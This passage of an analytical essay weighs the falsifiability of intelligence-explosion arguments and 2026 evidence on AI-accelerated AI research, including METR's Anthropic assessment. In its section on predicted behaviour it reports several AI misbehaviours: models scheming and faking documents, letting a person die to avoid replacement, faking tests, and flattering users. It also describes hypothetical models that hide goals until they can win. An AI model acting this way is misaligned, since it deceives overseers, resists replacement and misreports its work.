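The critics ask for a theory that has already succeeded at something easier than predicting superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. But they call a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible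 with both all along. In Lakatos's terms, the critics are accusing the research programme of degenerating.

They also compare the book's method to theology, by which they don't just mean that it is wrong. Belief in a flat Earth is wrong but not theological, because it starts from something people observe. The book reminds them of theology because its theory is about ideal, immensely powerful beings that don't exist, and it is supported by long chains of abstract reasoning and explained in allegories, with salvation or extinction at the end. The comparison adds little to the argument. Physicists also reason at length about ideal objects that don't exist, such as frictionless planes, and we trust them because their theories keep passing tests.

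One part of the essay does concern the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers must solve the problem before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because they will get no second try. Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be such a sharp line. They expect AI to spend a long time in Microsoft's position, too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to conquer the world, while people find and correct its faults. A fast enough explosion would leave no time for this. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's supplement that speed doesn't matter. They compare AI to dragons, which would roast anyone trying to enslave them once they were fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows this about them.

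The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports Garfinkel's earlier criticism that these arguments often rely on toy thought experiments and vague concepts such as "optimisation power". He also doubted the huge jumps in a single system's abilities that many of the scenarios involve. Vague concepts can be replaced with measurable ones, as economists showed by building their models on algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit.

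### How good the replies are

Yudkowsky answered the charge of unfalsifiability in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), before Mechanize's founders made it. He imagined a salesman for a pyramid scheme in which every past investor who withdrew money after two years received 144 per cent of what they had put in. The salesman calls it "empirical" to expect the same for the next investors, and dismisses any suspicion about the owner's motives as mere theory. But both an honest genius and a swindler who wanted to attract more money would have paid those early investors, so the record fits both theories equally well. We have to choose between them using what else we know, such as how hard it is to earn 20 per cent every year without fail.

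In the same way, an AI would behave well if it wanted to help people, but also if it had other plans and knew people were watching. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts an AI's future behaviour only from its good record. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could lead us to suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They are right that a possible hidden motive is not evidence of a real one. We trust the coworker and distrust the pyramid scheme because we know a lot about both. We have no comparable experience of superintelligent machines, so the parable shows that we need a theory of their motives, but not that Yudkowsky's theory is correct.

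#### Dangers that appear only above a threshold

Yudkowsky's essay also describes stages that AI might pass through. Early models are too simple to consider harming people. Later ones talk openly about foolish plans to do so, until their makers train them to stop. More capable models learn to hide their goals, and the most capable act only when they expect to win. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay at the Effective Altruism Forum argued more generally that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable.

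The reply succeeds against the demand that every danger should already be visible in a weak form, because a system's failure to do something it can't do is not evidence of whether it would do it if it could. But anyone who relies on a threshold has to say where it is or what we should see on the way there. *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a version of the reply that does neither. In that version, if current models aren't dangerous in the way the arguments predict, this is "just evidence that they're not AGI yet" (artificial general intelligence), so no safe system could ever count against the theory.

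Enrico Fermi's team tested the theory behind their reactor, which also had a threshold, before the reaction became self-sustaining. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and used the measurements to predict the layer at which the threshold would be reached. If the neutron count had stopped rising halfway up, they would have known that something was wrong. Proponents of an intelligence explosion could similarly predict how much each new model should speed up research while people are still involved.

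Yudkowsky warns against making too much of falsifiability. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, a single toss has a 50 per cent chance of refuting the second person and no chance of refuting the first, but that is no reason to prefer the second theory. Twenty heads in a row would still be strong evidence against the fair-coin theory, because a fair coin would produce them only about once in a million attempts. An intelligence explosion would happen only once, but AI research produces new measurements every month, so the argument's defenders have many chances to make predictions that can be tested.

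He also imagines someone running blindly towards a cliff. A bystander may not know whether the runner will be falling in five seconds, but that doesn't make "I will fly" the more scientific theory. The bystander does know that the runner is getting closer to the edge, and anyone can check this.

#### Deduction from supported premises

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that if a future technology logically implies certain risks, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence. This is right, within limits, because a valid deduction gives its conclusion as much support as its premises have. For example, nobody has watched our sun become a red giant, but astronomers have good reason to expect it in about five billion years, because it follows from well-tested physics and observations of other stars.

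Deriving a prediction from a theory adds no evidence for the theory, so this reply only partly answers the objection. Barnett and colleagues already accept predictions that "follow from a theory that has evidential support", but they object that the theory behind the intelligence explosion has none. The premise that still needs support is Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

#### Behaviour that the theory is said to predict

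The most direct reply is that the theory *has* made predictions about current systems. In the book's online supplement, on a page called *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list behaviour that looks to them "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts":

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, faked legal documents and left secret notes for itself.
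- In an artificial scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to let a person die to avoid being replaced.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by faking the tests.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

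The list disproves the claim that the theory has nothing to do with existing systems, but it is much less convincing as a set of successful predictions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since people also flatter, cheat and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. The LessWrong user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers with stranger cases, such as GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, becoming fascinated with spirals in some conversations.

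Neither side has said what observations would count against its theory. People have done so many terrible and peculiar things that "human drives" can explain almost any AI behaviour, and "alien drives" can explain the rest. The human theory does have a more specific idea behind it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train models on vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives the models human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty. This idea would become testable if someone predicted which kinds of misbehaviour should become rarer as models learn more from people and less from trial and error.

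Researchers also knew that trained systems cheat by exploiting badly designed rewards before Yudkowsky began writing about the danger. Another commenter at the Effective Altruism Forum cites a 1998 paper about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. By Lakatos's standard, Yudkowsky and Soares get credit for taking the problem seriously but not for discovering it.

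Proponents of the argument also have to treat evidence consistently. They count bad behaviour in favour of their theory and regard good behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train models to seem nice. That can be reasonable, but by the ordinary rules of probability, if finding misbehaviour should make us more confident in a theory, looking hard and finding none should make us at least a little less confident.

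Another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, covers a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares. If an AI's good qualities tend to occur together, it might be easier to make one that is good in every respect. They answer that a language model switches between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that chooses among them. They may be right, but this moves the claim from behaviour that anyone can observe to inner workings that researchers can barely read. The claim would be testable, as the prediction of Neptune was, if they said what researchers will find there when their tools improve. Until then, it could be positing something that doesn't exist, as astronomers did with the planet Vulcan.

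Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, is more modest in his reply to a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He distinguishes a lack of evidence for an idea from evidence against it, and he thinks one short book should not make a non-expert as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. This is the best defence of the book, but it is also a concession, because Yudkowsky and Soares's own confidence then rests on years of work that readers can't easily inspect.

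### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics make untestable claims too. "AI will never do X" can be tested in principle, since a single machine that does X would refute it. Its usual weakness is that people can change their minds about what counts as X, as they did about whether playing chess takes intelligence. A sceptic who says that AI will never do "truly original" research should therefore specify in advance what result would be original enough.

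Some sceptics have made fairly specific predictions. According to the AI safety researcher Ren, *AI Snake Oil*, a project by two computer scientists who doubt many claims about AI, predicted that AI would not outperform trained people at forecasting political events for at least a decade. Ren disagreed and gave a 60 per cent chance that it would do so by the end of November 2026. One result that Ren said would settle the matter was AI getting a lower Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts, than a respected platform such as Metaculus on a representative set of questions. With a measure like that, the sceptics' prediction could be proved wrong at any time in the decade. The psychologist Gary Marcus was less exact. He predicted that household robots would be all demonstration and very little product in 2026, but didn't say how many robots would be more than "very little".

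Barnett and colleagues' own optimism also needs to be testable. They expect people to keep AI safe by noticing problems and correcting them, and cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But whenever a model causes serious harm, they can say that its makers will fix the next one. To make the claim testable, they would have to name a kind of failure and say how quickly it should become rarer as models become more capable.

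"A bottleneck will appear" is the hardest claim to test. Like "there will be an explosion some day", it sets no deadline, so no amount of rapid progress can refute it. Chollet and Thorstad both give good reasons to expect bottlenecks, but to forecast one, a sceptic has to say what will run short, when, and how much the shortage will slow progress. For example, a sceptic who expects AI companies to run short of chips for experiments could predict that a laboratory which doubles its AI researchers, but not its chips, will speed up its algorithmic progress by less than 10 per cent. If progress sped up by 60 per cent, the sceptic would be wrong about chips. They could then blame data or electricity instead, as long as they also said how much that shortage would slow progress.

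## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

In 2026, people could start checking forecasts like these, because AI companies were using their own models for much of their research and published some figures about it. The figures cover separate parts of the feedback loop: how much more researchers get done with AI, how much faster models improve as a result, and whether that improvement is large enough to sustain itself. A good result on one part doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, since someone who writes code ten times faster may still have to wait a month for a training run.

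### How much more researchers get done

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

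Anthropic's experiments are more informative. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But people set the goal and the scoring in advance, and models have improved most on such tasks.

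Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent. Because the test included only bad choices by researchers, a model could win most of the comparisons and still have worse judgement overall, so the improvement within five months is more informative than the score.

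In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

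People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are the weakest evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff who voted with emoji in the company's Slack channels put the figure at about 12 times on average for the best internal model. METR considered the October votes very loose evidence. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

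METR distrusts such estimates because of its own research. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them faster. METR started a larger trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable, partly because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become useful, but it also meant that the trial left out the people AI probably helped most.

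An intelligence explosion requires more capable AI to add to research effort, and these measurements bear on whether it does. It plainly does, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it adds.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at the company for eleven weeks, starting on 12 August. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

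The main measurement in METR's published report uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
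| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A pace 1.9 times the old one means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects the uncertainty, especially since METR said most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence METR could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

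METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it was much less sure of the 80 per cent, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

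Readers can't check most of METR's assessment because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." They cover estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be one of the assessment's most important findings, but the public can't check the evidence for it.

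Anthropic had a reason to report a large speedup. It was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* for the Associated Press, and investors like to hear that a company is speeding up. But it also had reasons to report a smaller one, because its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down and its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. In August, it had said in the public version of a report that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible.

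METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make METR easier to trust but don't make up for the missing evidence.

### Other explanations of the faster pace

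Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, AI may not be the main reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the best scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, which had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were too weak at the time.

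Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer, since the earlier period then contains OpenAI's acceleration. METR offered two other explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

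METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace up since then. A new training method can evidently support faster progress for some time, since OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate long after 2024. A year of fast progress is therefore not enough to show that a continuing cause, such as AI assistance, is at work. METR's published evidence does not answer this objection, though it saw unpublished evidence that may.

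The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. A sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old pace, also fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump could explain the whole change if only the public models are considered, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. That seems right, but there could still have been both a jump and a smaller change of pace.

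Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. A third researcher favours an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

We therefore have fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, and weaker evidence that AI caused most of the change.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

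Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, according to the Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

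This counts against the idea that a laboratory will speed up noticeably as soon as AI writes most of its code, but not against Good's claim or Chalmers's, which are about machines that can design better machines than people can.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links the remark to a faster launch schedule. Kavukcuoglu seems to have used the phrase broadly, to mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next models.

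Both statements could be true, even though his remark sounds like a reversal. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same speed. AI would then be a major factor in progress, but progress would not speed up. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had raised this possibility in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, if each release is a smaller improvement.

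Google has commercial reasons to report either steady, well-controlled progress, which may reassure regulators, or self-improving AI, which may impress customers. The October report deserves more weight because it describes a measured trend, while the interview gives one executive's opinion of what caused that trend. But nobody outside the company can inspect the index.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

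Suppose METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must then be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. **Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute.** Researchers improve only the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
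2. **Better algorithms depend on labour and experiments.** Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. If AI adds only labour, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. **Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.** Progress has already been fast for months, so keeping it up now takes more labour than it did at the start. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times, and calls it very uncertain.

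The figure in the first step depends on how much algorithms used to contribute. If they supplied half of all progress, they now have to supply that half plus an amount equal to the entire old pace, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If they supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. She notes that the result is close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate could easily have been 5 or 20 and the staff figure was based on emoji.

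The second step carries most of the weight. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of that number ranged from about zero to 2.58. Suppose that research has to go 2.5 times as fast, with labour and experiments starting out equally important. The labour this takes is:

- about 4.5 times as much if the elasticity is 2.58
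- a little over 6 times as much if it is 1
- nearly 12 times as much if it is 0.7
- impossible to supply if it is 0.5, because then even unlimited labour can only double the speed of research

If AI labour has more than doubled the pace of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, a shortage of computing power can't limit progress as much as an elasticity of 0.5 implies. METR's result would then be some evidence against the strictest bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not rule out. This evidence depends on the claim that AI caused the acceleration, and it no longer holds if the true speed-up is closer to the factor of 1.4 that METR found for all developers.

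Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace does not show whether the acceleration compounds.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic's progress sped up while the company was also adding people and chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without any such growth in outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI would have to help for this to happen:

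1. In recent years, research effort, meaning people and chips together, has roughly tripled each year. So has the efficiency of algorithms. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore needed a doubling of effort to keep the pace steady.
2. If people and chips stop growing, better AI has to supply that doubling of effort by itself.
3. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
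4. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, the loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the real figure roughly, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself, though not by a huge margin. The researchers thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but they also thought the gain per point was rising, and they did not rule out the loop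 becoming self-sustaining in the near future.

Of these results, this calibration comes closest to testing Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because it estimates whether a gain in capability makes the next gain at least as easy. It is also very sensitive to its inputs. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, a level the loop would already have passed.

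Changes in the other direction matter just as much. A fourfold gain for researchers is not a fourfold gain in research effort, because research also takes experiments. If labour counts for half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, the gain per point is much smaller:

| Speed-up of researchers | Index points gained meanwhile | Weight of labour in research | Gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
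| 4 times | 16 | all of it | 9 per cent |
| 4 times | 16 | half | 4 per cent |
| 2 times | 16 | half | 2 per cent |
| 10 times | 29 | half | 4 per cent |

With a twofold speed-up and half the weight on labour, the loop is about seven times too weak to sustain itself. Naam, who cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, concluded that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, so his estimate doesn't require unusual assumptions. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so someone who distrusts the figures from Anthropic's staff could easily reach Naam's conclusion.

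Naam published his case on 27 September, almost six weeks before METR's assessment. He argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR has since found some at Anthropic. This finding affects his estimate of the loop's strength less, because progress can speed up while the loop remains below the threshold, as long as the numbers of people and chips keep increasing. He had also written that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be the next to do so.

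The last row of the table uses Cotra's figures. According to dprkay, Anthropic's version of the index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If a point means roughly the same on both versions, and if AI went from no help to a tenfold speed-up within that year, research effort rose by about 4 per cent per point, which is only about a quarter of what a self-sustaining loop needs if the threshold is 15 per cent. Cotra and Naam disagree sharply about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but on these assumptions her tenfold speed-up is nearly compatible with his weak loop.

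Cotra could reply that an average over the past year is a poor guide to the next one. People slow down the rest of the work while they still do part of it, and the gain per point could rise steeply once AI does all of it. This argument is reasonable, and METR's interviews give it a little support. Staff described "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions there without people, so the steep rise is still a prediction.

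### A faster pace and an accelerating one

On the index, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line. METR's main analysis fits a line that becomes steeper once, in October 2025. Anthropic's essay describes a similar change in METR's time horizon, which used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. An intelligence explosion would require the line to keep getting steeper even after the company stopped adding people and chips.

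There are hints that Anthropic's pace of progress may have kept rising. In dprkay's view, it was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times. But with so few models and such large errors, a single change of pace could also explain the data. dprkay also suggests that because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, the scores may be pushed towards straight lines regardless of how capabilities are actually changing.

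Better data may be hard to get. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks behind its index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If the tests run out of difficult questions, the scores could level off while the models keep improving.

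Thorstad asked for good reasons to expect very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. One year of faster progress at one company, with people still directing the work, can't provide those reasons, but it does make the beginning of Good's process observable for the first time.

To find out whether the loop is getting stronger, Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how much the companies spend on each research input, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR has seen estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them.

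## How probable an explosion is, and how well forecasters have done

New measurements can raise or lower people's estimates of how probable an explosion is, but their final estimates also depend on their *prior probability*, which is how probable they thought it was before seeing the measurements. Thorstad thinks this prior should be very low. He appeals to the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and in a footnote he defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior.

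Defined this way, the principle is hard to reject, because the rules of probability imply that an improbable claim needs strong evidence to become probable. The disagreement is about whether an explosion deserves a low prior. Thorstad argues that it does because it requires unusual growth that continues until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. He doesn't say how low the prior should be.

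Thorstad also risks counting some facts twice. His next reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, as they did with drugs, crops and chips. If explosive growth seems unusual because earlier technologies ran into this problem, the prior already takes those technologies into account, and they shouldn't lower the probability again as new evidence.

### Choosing a comparison class

People often set a prior by finding similar cases, called a *comparison class*, and counting how many turned out the same way. This is difficult for AI because it resembles many different things.

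Suppose we compare AI with 50 major technologies, such as the steam engine and antibiotics, and judge that none kept accelerating through several orders of magnitude. Laplace's rule, which we used earlier to estimate the bias of a coin, then gives the next technology a 1 in 52 chance of doing so, or about 2 per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson preferred to compare AI with past jumps in economic growth, and defended this choice against Yudkowsky in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. By Hanson's rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialised. The jump to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the jump to industry made it nearly 70 times faster. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

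Both of the growth modes that have ended gave way to a faster one. If we apply Laplace's rule to those two cases, the chance that industrial growth will also give way to something faster is 75 per cent. That is much higher than 2 per cent, but it is the probability of a different event. It covers a shift to faster growth at any date, whether or not the growth comes from machines that redesign themselves. Hanson expected any such growth to spread through many firms that trade and copy one another, and doubted that a single AI project would race ahead of everyone else.

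Yudkowsky objected that farmers and factory workers had the same kind of brain as foragers. He argued that if AI changes the thing doing the thinking, earlier history is a poor guide. He preferred to compare an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Hanson replied that anyone can describe a coming event so that it looks unique, and that we should trust concepts that have already proved useful on a lot of past data.

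Hanson's rule is a sensible protection against wishful thinking, but a well-understood mechanism is better evidence than a comparison class. Almost every lump of uranium ore in the Earth's history has failed to sustain a chain reaction, so a forecaster who only counted lumps would have given Fermi's pile almost no chance of working. Fermi could ignore that record because he had measured how neutrons behave. Nobody understands the feedback loop in AI research nearly as well, so comparison classes still matter there.

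In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. This long history of acceleration is only modest evidence that acceleration is the usual pattern and that the steadier growth of recent decades is what needs explaining, because the population curve also fitted two thousand years of data and then failed.

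Given all this, priors of a few per cent and 30 per cent are both defensible. A prior of one in a million is much harder to defend, because it would require great confidence that AI belongs in the same class of technologies as the steam engine.

### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should move a prior. The numbers in this example are only illustrative:

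1. A reader gives an explosion a 5 per cent chance. We can picture 1,000 possible futures, with an explosion in 50 of them and none in the other 950.
2. A report of faster AI research comes out. Suppose that such a report would appear in 60 per cent of the futures with an explosion and 20 per cent of those without one, so it is three times likelier if an explosion is coming.
3. The report therefore appears in 30 futures with an explosion and 190 without.
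4. The reader is in one of these 220 futures. The chance of an explosion is now 30 out of 220, or about 14 per cent.

So evidence that clearly favours an explosion can leave it improbable. Readers who start elsewhere end up elsewhere, even if they agree completely about the report:

| Chance before the report | Chance after it | Similar independent reports needed to pass 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
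| 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 |
| 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 3 |
| 30 per cent | 56 per cent | 1 |

The most and least sceptical readers were 29 percentage points apart before reading the report and 53 points apart afterwards, although neither made a mistake or refused to listen.

Readers also disagree about the factor of three. For example, METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Someone who expects the loop to fade may still have expected AI to help researchers a great deal in 2026. For that person, the finding is about equally likely whether or not the loop fades, so it should barely change the probability they give to an explosion.

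Readers can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Cotra's tenfold estimate starts from METR's figure, so the two are not independent. A reader starting at 5 per cent who treated METR's report, Cotra's essay and a newspaper story about them as three independent pieces of evidence would wrongly arrive at 59 per cent.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveying many people who know the field avoids relying on a single person's prior. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked some of them about an argument for an intelligence explosion. In this argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Just over half of those who answered thought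 the argument had at least an about even chance of being broadly correct, and the median answer fell in the band from 41 to 60 per cent.

That is much more support than one might expect for an extraordinary claim, but the argument in the question was fairly modest. Its premise was that AI already did nearly all the research, and its conclusion was only that the loop *could* have this effect. A tenfold speed-up is also far short of the growth that Thorstad doubts, so a researcher could agree with both the argument and Thorstad.

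In the same team's 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty years. Most of these researchers therefore expected something closer to Chalmers's timescale of decades than to an explosion lasting months.

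Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the combined forecast didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

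These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers answered them before AI did much AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a newer panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. The panel considered an AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050.

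The overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent) than 50, as far as we can combine two medians. We also can't infer from the date whether an explosion would follow.

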